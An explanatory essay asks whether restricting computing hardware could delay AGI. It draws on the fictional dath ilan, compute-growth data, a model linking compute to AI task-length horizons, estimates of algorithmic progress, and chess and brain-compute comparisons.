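# Could restricting computing hardware delay AGI?

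## What did dath ilan do to its computers, and what would the same policy be here?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Many researchers fear that someone will build AGI before anyone solves alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people want. Some proposals aim to give them more time by restricting computing hardware. Training a modern AI system takes an enormous amount of calculation, known as compute, which requires chips that are hard to make. A government that controls the chips may therefore be able to slow AI development. Restrictions range from export rules already in force to proposed treaties that would cap AI computing worldwide.

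The most thorough version of the policy exists only in fiction. In 2014 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher who has warned about AGI for two decades, invented a parallel Earth called dath ilan. Its technology is about level with ours or slightly behind, but its people are far better at acting together. At school they learn economics and decision theory, the study of how to choose well. They settle many public questions with prediction markets, where traders bet on what will happen and the prices serve as forecasts. A reviewer of *Planecrash*, a serial novel Yudkowsky co-wrote about a dath ilani stranded in a medieval fantasy world, says dath ilan has no coordination failures. When the dath ilani see that their society is heading somewhere bad, they all change course together, even those who would gain by not cooperating.

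### What the texts say about computing

Yudkowsky has heavily revised dath ilan, which began as an April Fools' joke about a society that had solved its coordination problems. According to Glowfic Wiki's *dath ilan*, a reference page for readers of the stories, it has since become a world built on the premise that Yudkowsky is the median person, and some early details may no longer hold.

The joke was a 2014 blog post, "My April Fools' Day Confession", whose narrator claims to be a dath ilani who woke up in Yudkowsky's body. He recalls that computing "stalled around 10 years" before he left, and he is now fairly sure that dath ilan could have built faster chips if its leaders had thought it wise. He also recalls that nobody at home discussed nanotechnology, superviruses or advanced machine intelligence, although the leaders must have thought of all three. Meanwhile, the abstract theory of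 self-modifying agents got a surprising amount of publicity, and he guesses that the leaders wanted as many people as possible to examine the theory their AI developers were using. In this version, the narrator is a layman who infers that the halt was deliberate and never learned how anyone enforced it.

Yudkowsky returned to the persona in a later Facebook Q&A, also on an April 1. When a reader asked what his home world's biggest problem was, he supposed that the "Senior Very Serious People" there worried about AGI. His reasons were that nobody ever talked about it, that computing had advanced slowly compared with Earth, and that his schooling happened to have prepared him to reason well about AGI the moment he heard of it. The official explanation for those lessons involved hypothetical aliens and economic breakdown. This account differs from the 2014 one, in which computing had stalled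 rather than advanced slowly.

A story from the revised setting shows the decision. The Keepers are an order of specially trained people who handle knowledge that is dangerous to spread. A few generations before the story's present, the highest Keeper meets the nine Legislators in secret and then addresses an emergency closed assembly of 324 Representatives. She tells them that civilization must turn much of its effort from thriving to surviving. This requires "controls and slowdowns and halts" on several major technologies, backed by electronic surveillance more pervasive than anyone had considered allowing. It also requires about a fifth of the world's ablest people, present and future, to appear to burn out or retire and then work on a secret project. She withholds her reasons from the Representatives because the safeguards against leaks do not exist yet. Her world freezes its dead in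 the hope of reviving them, but she then kills herself in a way that rules out revival. The Representatives adopt the plan. Readers infer that computing is the main restricted technology and that the restriction lasts until the project has solved alignment.

In another story, dath ilan also limits how many people can program its computers. The Keepers have bet in the prediction markets against teaching average children more computer science, saying only that people would later vote it a bad idea. Most things the Keepers bet against do not happen.

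The ten-year stall comes from the 2014 version, and the plan spanning generations comes from the later one. They could fit together as a long slowdown that ended in a full stop, but that is a reconstruction. Yudkowsky has also indicated that he gives dath ilan better than a 97% chance of solving alignment. That figure reflects how much he thinks coordination helps, but it isn't evidence that chip limits work, because he decides what happens in his own fiction.

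### What Yudkowsky grants his world

Several assumptions in the fiction make the policy far easier there than it would be here. Dath ilan has a single world government, so no rival country can keep making faster chips and no smuggler has a foreign buyer. It started generations early. It kept the reason secret, so the average adult has never heard of AGI. In the later stories, according to Glowfic Wiki, the civilization has also screened off its whole history at great expense, for reasons that are secret too. Its roughly one billion people have an average IQ of 143 on Earth's scale, and they trust the Keepers enough to give up useful technology without an explanation.

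Some readers found the secrecy the hardest part to believe. One objected that a free market would expose the conspiracy. The company with the fastest computers drives the others out of business, so Moore's law (the steady doubling of what fits on a chip) stops only if every company agrees to stop it, and an agreement that wide would be hard to hide. Another reader replied that the narrator is only an average man, and that the average person on Earth also never hears of many world-changing ideas, such as iterated embryo selection, a proposed way to run many generations of selective breeding in a laboratory. This reader argued that in a culture whose intellectuals understood that certain topics should stay private, even people on the fringes would stop discussing them publicly.

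That reply explains how the reason for the halt could be kept secret, but not how the halt itself could be. Anyone shopping for a computer can see that this year's model is no faster than last year's, and chip engineers would know whether physics or a rule was limiting them. A government might still manage to hide why the rule exists by giving a duller explanation. This would be easier in dath ilan, which has no second civilization to compare itself with. The 2014 narrator realizes that something was odd only after he has seen Earth's computers.

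The dispute hardly matters on Earth, because the dangers of AGI are not secret here. Politicians and newspapers discuss them every week, so any halt would have to be an open law. Only the part of the objection about enforcement still applies. The first company or country to break the law would gain a large advantage, so the penalty would have to outweigh it.

### Chips, and how to count what they do

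A chip is a small piece of silicon covered in electronic switches called transistors. The main chip in a recent high-end phone has well over ten billion. Chips are made in factories called fabs. Apple designs the iPhone's processor, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes it in its own fabs. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node, and a newer node fits more transistors into the same area. The "3-nanometre" in phone advertisements is the name of a node, and the number no longer measures any part of the chip.

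Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel. In 1965 he observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. The interval has been about two years for much of the time since. At that pace, the number doubles ten times in twenty years, so a laptop chip has about a thousand times as many transistors as one made twenty years earlier.

The processor in a laptop is general-purpose hardware that can run a spreadsheet, a film or a game. An AI accelerator is less versatile, but it can do a great many of the calculations in neural networks at once. Neural networks are the programs behind modern AI, and their calculations consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. When someone asks a chatbot for a recipe, the answer usually comes from accelerators in a distant data centre.

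The unit of calculation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Adding $1.99 to $3.49 at a shop till is one FLOP. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator released in 2022, can do about a million billion (10^15) per second at the precision common in AI training. A shop assistant who managed one a second would need some 30 million years to match that single second. The compute that goes into training an AI system follows by multiplication:

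total FLOP = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × running time in seconds

Ten thousand H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their top speed come to roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

### One premise, four policies

"Hold back the computers" could mean four different laws on Earth, and they act on different parts of that multiplication.

A chip-progress freeze would ban making chips better than today's but would not limit how many are made. This is the closest match to the 2014 text, where the leaders forgo faster chips, and a few people have seriously proposed it for Earth. Its weakness is that a company that cannot buy faster chips can buy more of the same ones. A hundred thousand H100s would deliver ten times the compute of ten thousand over the same 90 days. They would also cost about ten times as much to buy and power, so the freeze would still limit how much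 compute a company could afford.

Under a production cap, governments would limit how many advanced chips the fabs make. The total number of chips would grow more slowly but would not shrink, because chips already sold keep working for years and each year's allowance adds more.

Governments already control who gets chips, mainly through export controls, which limit which foreigners may buy a country's chips and chipmaking tools. Dath ilan has no equivalent because it has no foreigners. Export controls change who holds the chips but may leave the world total about the same. They can set back one country's AI companies but do little to delay AGI if the companies closest to AGI keep their supply.

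A compute cap limits the total FLOP in one training run or the amount of hardware in one place. Yudkowsky, who created dath ilan, called for such limits in the real world in his 2023 essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. His central demand was to limit what people do with chips. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of GPUs (graphics processors, the family of chips that includes the H100) and cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. The cap would be lowered over the years, because training methods keep getting more efficient and a fixed cap would allow ever stronger systems.

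The four policies would share enforcement measures. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has published a list of the capabilities needed to stop AI progress, grouped under chip location, chip manufacturing and compute monitoring. Tracking shipments and gathering chips into a few registered data centres would help control who gets them. It would also help enforce a compute cap, since inspectors cannot measure a training run on machines they have not found. Watching for new fabs, restricting their equipment and inspecting their output would support a production cap or a freeze about equally well.

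Any such policy would have to specify which chips it covers. Dath ilan seems to have slowed computers of every kind. A law on Earth could cover only AI accelerators and let phones and laptops keep improving. That would burden ordinary buyers much less, and voters here have no Keepers to reassure them. But it would work only as long as general-purpose machines cannot do the accelerators' job, and better processors and better software both make them more able to do it.

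### The difference in starting point

Dath ilan's leaders stopped chip progress generations ahead, when their current chips were presumably far too weak for AGI. Earth has no such margin, since AI systems in December 2026 already do a good deal of the work of AI research.

One run of the AI Futures Model, a mathematical model of AI progress, has AI taking over an AI company's coding work in 2030 and superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the best human experts, arriving in 2031. Superintelligence is more demanding than the definition of AGI given above, so on that run AGI arrives no later than 2031. Some forecasters expect AGI sooner. If the forecast is roughly right, a freeze that began today would hold chips at a level that may already be good enough for AGI, while fabs kept producing more of them. Rules about future chips would have a few years at most to make a difference. A compute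 cap could act sooner because it also covers the chips that companies have already installed.

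## How much would AI slow if computing hardware stopped growing?

The compute behind leading AI systems grows because companies buy more chips each year and each dollar buys more computation. A freeze on chip progress would end only the second source of growth, while a strict production cap would end both. How much either would slow AI depends on how much each source contributes to that growth and how strongly AI ability responds to compute.

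### More money and better chips

Training compute for leading language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of running estimates from a research institute that studies the industry. The cost of training has grown 3.5 times a year. Price-performance, the calculation that a dollar of hardware buys, has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. Together the last two come close to the first:

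3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2 times a year

On a logarithmic scale, which suits growth rates that multiply, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in compute and price-performance for about a quarter. This split is rough because the price-performance figure covers fewer years than the compute figure.

Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI chips grew 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It divided the total rated performance of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid, in constant dollars. Price-performance rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Most of the gain comes with new generations, so a freeze would remove most of it. Some would remain because old chips get cheaper. For example, an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in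 2025. Buyers could also switch to existing chips sold at thinner profit margins.

A freeze would also raise demand for electricity, because newer chips do more calculation per watt. OpenAI's data-centre power grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its compute grew about 17-fold over the same two years, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). With its 2023 mix of chips, OpenAI would have needed more than 3 gigawatts for the same compute.

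Better chips contribute more to growth in the world's computing power than to growth at the leading companies. The computing power of all AI chips sold grows about 2.5-fold a year. The large cloud companies raise their capital spending by about 70% a year, and multiplying that 1.7-fold growth by a 1.49-fold annual gain in price-performance gives about 2.5. On those figures, price-performance supplies over two fifths of the world's growth. Computing power at OpenAI and Anthropic has grown faster than the world's because they have raised spending faster and taken a larger share of the world's chips.

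Spending cannot keep tripling for long. Epoch AI expects worldwide capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and two more triplings would bring it to about 9%. Unless AI makes the economy grow much faster, budgets will have to level off, and better chips will then become the main source of growth in compute. A freeze on chip improvements that would remove a quarter of the growth in training compute today would remove most of it once budgets level off. Companies would still add to their stock of chips, because even a flat budget buys more every year.

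### What a production cap would leave

A production cap ends both kinds of growth only if it limits computing power, not just the number of chips. If it limited only the number, chipmakers could keep making each chip faster. Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of its P100, launched in 2016. A better unit for the cap is the H100-equivalent, which measures AI chips by how many H100s would match their performance.

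The world's stock of chips would keep growing even if production stopped growing. The stock tripled in 2025, so chips sold that year made up two thirds of the year-end total. If governments had then capped annual output at the 2025 level, the stock would take about three years to triple again.

The leading companies could also grow by taking over chips that others use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest ran services such as other companies' chatbots, social media recommendation systems and image generators. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from its rival xAI. If OpenAI and Anthropic could rent every AI chip in the world, their combined compute would rise five- to sevenfold. That is less than a year and a half of growth at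 OpenAI's past pace of fourfold a year. A cap would therefore constrain these two companies later than the industry as a whole, and how much later would depend on how much they could pay to outbid other users.

### A model of task length and compute

Compute growth matters here only for its effect on AI ability, which is often measured by the length of task an AI system can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times human experts on software tasks, then fits a curve that predicts an AI system's chance of success from the human time. The system's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the system works. A system with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a human expert two hours.

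METR researchers found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that this task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Compute grew exponentially over the same years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker modeled the connection between the two in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (November 2025) to estimate the effect of slower compute growth.

Their model starts from two equations. In the first, task length Y depends on effective compute:

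Y = F(A × C)

C is the compute used in training, and A is algorithmic efficiency. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach the same ability, A doubles. F can at first be any smooth function.

The second equation describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which A rises. E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, such as small training runs that test a new idea. The exponent λ sets how much progress speeds up when E increases. The exponent β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With β close to zero, a fixed amount of experimental compute would raise A by a steady percentage every year. With β equal to 1, the same compute would add a steady amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage as A grows. The equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who used the same form in 1995 to describe how research drives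 economic growth.

Dividing the second equation by A gives the percentage growth of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. For that growth to hold steady, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate. This happens when

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If A grows faster than this, new ideas become harder to find more quickly than added compute can offset, and A's growth slows until it matches this rate. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that at compute's current growth rate, half of any gap between the two rates closes within months.

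The last step combines the two. Suppose that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a company's research compute. Then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which task length rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Task length and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and in the model this can happen only if γ is constant. If γ is constant, the growth rate of task length is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length.

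Whitfill and colleagues estimate from data on existing AI systems that γ is about 0.45. With the same methods, ten times as much training compute would then let AI systems complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. They also cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which means experiment compute matters almost as much as training compute. On this model, a hardware limit slows AI because companies train smaller systems and also learn less about how to train them.

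Freezing chip progress would remove about a quarter of the growth in compute, so the model predicts that task length would grow about a quarter more slowly. The doubling time would rise from seven months to about nine, and four years of progress would take a little over five. That is a modest delay for a policy that would halt one of the world's most profitable lines of engineering. The delay would become much longer once budgets stopped rising.

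### How well the model fits

If γ is constant, task length plotted against training compute, with both on logarithmic scales, should form a straight line for any group of AI systems built with the same methods. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which contains models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods. They estimated most of the task lengths from scores on other benchmarks. For Llama they also ran METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

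They then fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained about 91% of the variation left after allowing for those starting levels (R² = 0.906). The largest models fell somewhat below the line. One possible reason is that Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same body of text, so the ratio of text to model size fell as the models got bigger. That ratio has probably stayed closer to constant among the systems METR has measured. When the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that would have trained it equally well, R² rose to 0.949.

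A curve that flattens at high compute fits slightly better still, with an R² of 0.972. It would mean that each further tenfold increase in compute yields less than the last. Whitfill and colleagues consider their evidence consistent with the model but not decisive, since it comes from only two families.

A larger gap is that the test covers only the first equation. Methods stay fixed within a family, so the comparison cannot show whether they improve more slowly when researchers have less compute for experiments. The effect of a long hardware freeze would depend most on this part of the model.

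Measuring AI progress by task length adds some doubt as well. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, each doubling of task length added a roughly equal amount of difficulty, so a model that treats all doublings as equal is flawed only within that range.

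### The forecast, and the year since

To estimate dates with their model, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported in the press. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018 to 2025 rate. In this scenario, compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then slows. AI systems reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 if the trend in task length continues. They reach 80% reliability on these tasks seven years later than on trend.

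Harder milestones are delayed more because AI makes more of the progress toward them at the slower speed. Milestones that AI would reach before 2028 are hardly delayed. If the relation between compute and task length flattens as the better-fitting curve implies, the delays grow, with week-long tasks coming seven years late rather than two.

The scenario assumed that compute growth would not slow during this period, and a year later it has not. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. It reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

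The length of tasks that AI systems can complete has grown much faster than the old trend. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. In January 2026, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best system would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five. Within weeks, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which METR estimated at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) warned against taking that estimate literally because its 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. She still concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

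By then METR's tasks were becoming too easy for AI systems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that AI systems can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working month is about two doublings away, so at that pace AI systems would reach it around the middle of 2027, well before even the trend date of 2029.

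Task length now doubles every 3.6 months instead of every seven, so its growth rate has nearly doubled, but the growth rate of compute has not. Under the simple form of the model, task length should have kept growing at its old rate, so something else has changed.

One possible explanation for the speed-up is reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which an AI system practises tasks and learns from its successes. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributed the speed-up to companies moving compute into this stage, which had previously used very little. It predicted that the pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of the compute budget. This explanation would leave the model mostly intact, because the compute driving the speed-up would have grown faster than the total. The latest figures do not show the predicted slowdown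 yet.

The other candidate is AI itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and METR's guess that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised if the true speed were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If AI systems are doing research that used to need people, progress no longer depends only on compute for experiments, and the model leaves out part of what drives progress.

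Measurement error is unlikely to explain the whole speed-up. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran METR's analysis with realistic uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The task lengths were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, a change of that size takes about four months.

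These lengths also describe well-defined software tasks that a computer can grade. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark estimates of task length with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal research work. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times the lengths in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. So a forecast of when AI will complete month-long benchmark tasks is not a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and a delay measured on benchmarks may differ from the delay in ordinary work.

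### If compute stopped growing altogether

Whitfill and colleagues modelled a slowdown. A complete stop, with every company held to the compute it has today, follows from their second equation with a little algebra. When E is constant, E^λ is just a number. Call the percentage growth of A at the moment of the freeze g, and its level at that moment A₀. The equation becomes

dA/dt = g × A₀^β × A^(1−β)

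and its solution is

A(t) = A₀ × (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

Methods keep improving, but no longer exponentially. They improve by the same amount every year if β = 1, and quadratically if β = 0.5.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been growing about 3.5-fold a year, so g is ln 3.5, or about 1.25. With β = 1, efficiency would grow 2.25-fold in the first year of a freeze and only about 10% in the tenth. Over the decade, it would grow about 13-fold with β = 1 and 53-fold with β = 0.5, compared with about 276,000-fold on the old trend.

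The first equation converts this into task length. The table also includes a production cap that holds yearly output at its 2025 level, assuming no chips wear out, each company keeps its share of the total, and λ equals β. All the frozen and capped figures are derived from the model, with β between 0.5 and 1.

| Over ten years | Gain in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in task length |
|---|---|---|
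| Old trend continues | 276,000 times | 145,000 times |
| Chip output held at its 2025 level | 55 to 190 times | 16 to 27 times |
| Compute held fixed | 13 to 53 times | 3 to 6 times |

On the old trend, task length slightly more than tripled each year. Ten years with fixed compute would therefore produce roughly as much progress as 12 to 18 months did on that trend, while ten years of capped production would produce two to three years' worth.

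On fixed compute, AI would need six to sixteen years to go from tasks that take a person a working week, which it can do today, to tasks that take a working month. At the present pace it would need about seven months. The formula multiplies g, the rate at which methods improve, by time, and g appears nowhere else, so if methods are now improving twice as fast as the estimate of 3.5-fold a year implies, every wait is half as long. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year.

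Freezing chip progress would not produce these numbers, because companies could keep buying today's chips. Holding compute fixed would require either a cap that covers experiments as well as large training runs, or an end to AI chip production combined with a rule against accumulating existing chips. A cap on single training runs would still let E grow.

### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

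All of this assumes that the pace at which methods improve is limited by compute for experiments, not by the number of researchers. There is some reason to believe this. Whitfill and colleagues put final training at only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, so the company evidently thinks experiments are worth a great deal of money. That suggests experiments are useful, but it doesn't show that a company with ten times the researchers and no more chips would improve its methods no faster.

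Whitfill and colleagues also tested a version in which progress depends on both compute and researchers' labour, using an earlier estimate that gives labour about two thirds of the weight. OpenAI's staff has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year. In this version, halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of task length by about 45% instead of 50%, and they conclude that including labour hardly matters.

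That is right for a slowdown, because training compute still grows and still drives much of the progress. Under a complete freeze, labour is the only input that can still grow, so it matters far more. With the same weights and the same growth in staff, ten years of fixed compute would raise algorithmic efficiency by a factor of about 80 to 240, instead of 13 to 53. Task length would rise by a factor of 7 to 12. The freeze would still hold progress far below the old trend, but its effect would be several times weaker than the simple model implies.

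If a company's research staff grew 1.6 times a year for a decade, it would have 110 times as many researchers, more than any company could plausibly hire. AI systems that do research could supply that labour instead, but running them would take some of the same fixed stock of chips.

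## Could better software reach AGI on limited hardware?

Under a hardware limit, researchers could still find methods that need less compute, unless the limit comes with a ban on that research, as in some treaty proposals. If methods improve enough, a company could stay under a compute cap and still train a system that would once have needed far more compute than the cap allows. It is unclear how soon this could happen, because much of the past improvement in methods may have depended on growing compute.

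### How fast methods have improved

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known historical estimate of how quickly better methods have reduced the need for compute. Using a statistical model fitted to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, it estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three each year, or about 22,000 over the period. The compute used in training grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same years, and Ho concludes in a summary of the work that better methods mattered less than bigger training runs.

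The threefold figure is very uncertain. With updated data, its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The model also assumes that every company has equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the true growth rate as much as nine times slower.

Some other estimates are close to threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of threefold based on the falling price of using AI models. Recent estimates that include more kinds of improvement tend to be higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Its author, Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 study, says his guess could easily change.

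The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI fitted a trend line to the AI systems from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with less compute than any earlier system. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

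That is the rate at which the compute needed to repeat an earlier result falls. Distillation is one way to reduce it, by training a small model on the output of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the compute. But distillation needs a teacher, and nobody has an AGI to copy. Under a cap, distillation would help smaller groups catch up with systems trained before the cap, but it would be much less help to a company trying to surpass them.

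### Gains that appear only at scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a new method adds as much ability at a small budget as at a large one if it saves the same share of compute in every training run. If it saves a larger share in large runs, developers with more compute may gain much more from it.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by taking a small modern language model, reversing improvements from the past decade one at a time, and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to perform equally well. Most of the changes individually saved less than half the compute. Together they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Even after adding published estimates for improvements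 they had not tested, the researchers could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, far short of 22,000-fold.

They then trained models of several sizes and found that the savings from most methods did not grow with size. The exception in their experiments was the switch from LSTMs, an older network design that reads text one piece at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. In a theoretical calculation, the savings from a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text also depended on scale.

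At about 10^22 FLOP, the trend value for notable AI models in 2023 (the leading models used more), the improvements together would increase efficiency about 3,360-fold, by extrapolation. The new design and the new rule account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Improvements whose benefit grows with compute can also make progress look faster than it is. If a company kept training transformers with the same methods and only added compute, its efficiency would seem to rise about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage grows with larger runs, but it would not rise at all compared with the company's own previous model.

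A cap would limit the gains from designs that save more computing power at larger scales. Suppose a design cuts the computing power needed tenfold in small runs and a hundredfold in large ones. A company limited to small runs would get only the tenfold saving. A cap at the level of today's largest runs would preserve the savings already made but stop them growing, and a lower cap would reduce them. Improvements that work at any scale would continue.

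A public contest provides some evidence of how fast software would improve on limited hardware. Programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) used the contest's records and found that training efficiency at the size of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had risen about 1.6-fold a year, or about 2.2-fold with better training data included. Some of the winning techniques probably work only in the contest, but the pace of improvement has also increased recently.

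The case for scale-dependence relies on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP per run, and the 2023 figure is based on the assumption that the same trend holds for runs about 100,000 times larger. Ho and colleagues had looked for scale-dependent gains in their own data and judged them negligible. The LSTM experiments also left out the later stages of training, where much recent progress has happened, and did not test better data. Epoch AI notes that AI systems improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent methods.

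A long cap might also change what researchers look for. Companies that expect to have ten times more compute in two years have little reason to perfect methods for small runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that under a lasting limit researchers would turn to methods that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Past progress at small scale may therefore understate how much progress researchers would make if they all had to work at that scale.

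### The same question in chess

Chess is a small case where the contributions of hardware and software can be separated, because new programs can run on old machines. Fritz won the world computer chess championship in 1995. Measurements by Michael Hippke suggest that a modern program could have won it with about one-fiftieth of the computing Fritz used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a thousandfold, so by this measure hardware contributed much more than software.

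The comparison reverses when the target is modern play. No affordable amount of hardware would bring a 1995 program up to the standard of 2015, so the better software looks necessary. As with transformers and LSTMs, the value of better software depends on the target level of performance.

Hippke also estimated in 2020 that Stockfish, a free modern chess program, would play about as well on a 1994 desktop computer as Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If governments had stopped computers from improving in 1994 to prevent superhuman chess, the desktop computers people already had would have been almost powerful enough for it with modern software.

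But if computers had stopped improving in 1994, people might never have written Stockfish. Its developers test small changes by having the program play thousands of games against itself on computers much faster than those of 1994. Slow hardware also weakens chess programs based on neural networks more than it weakens other chess programs. So the example shows that a capable program can run on a weak machine, but not that people with only weak machines would find it.

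### Is there a floor?

The human brain is the only working example of general intelligence, so the amount of computation it does is a natural guess at how much is enough for AGI. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed several ways to estimate that amount in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

The most direct way to estimate the brain's computing power is to count the signals between its neurons. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and a typical neuron fires about once a second or less, so roughly 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it would need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second to match the brain.

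Another method is to take a fairly well understood part of the nervous system, such as the retina, find how much computing a program needs to do the same job, and scale up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec arrived at about 10^13 operations per second this way in 1988. Physics also gives a rough upper limit, because erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

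Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21. An H100, a chip from 2022, does about 10^15. By the first estimate, one H100 calculates as fast as a brain, although it may not have enough memory. If each synapse takes one byte to store, the brain's 10^14 synapses would fill the memory of more than a thousand H100s.

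These figures are for running a mind, but a cap on training limits the compute used to create one. A brain doing 10^15 FLOP per second for 30 years does about 10^24 FLOP in total. Ten thousand H100s running for 90 days do about 30 times as much. If an AI system could learn as efficiently as a child, companies would already have more than enough compute to train it. But a child starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 that all the nervous systems over that time did about 10^41 FLOP, far more than any computer can do. AI developers don't have to repeat all of that computation, but nobody knows how much of it they can skip.

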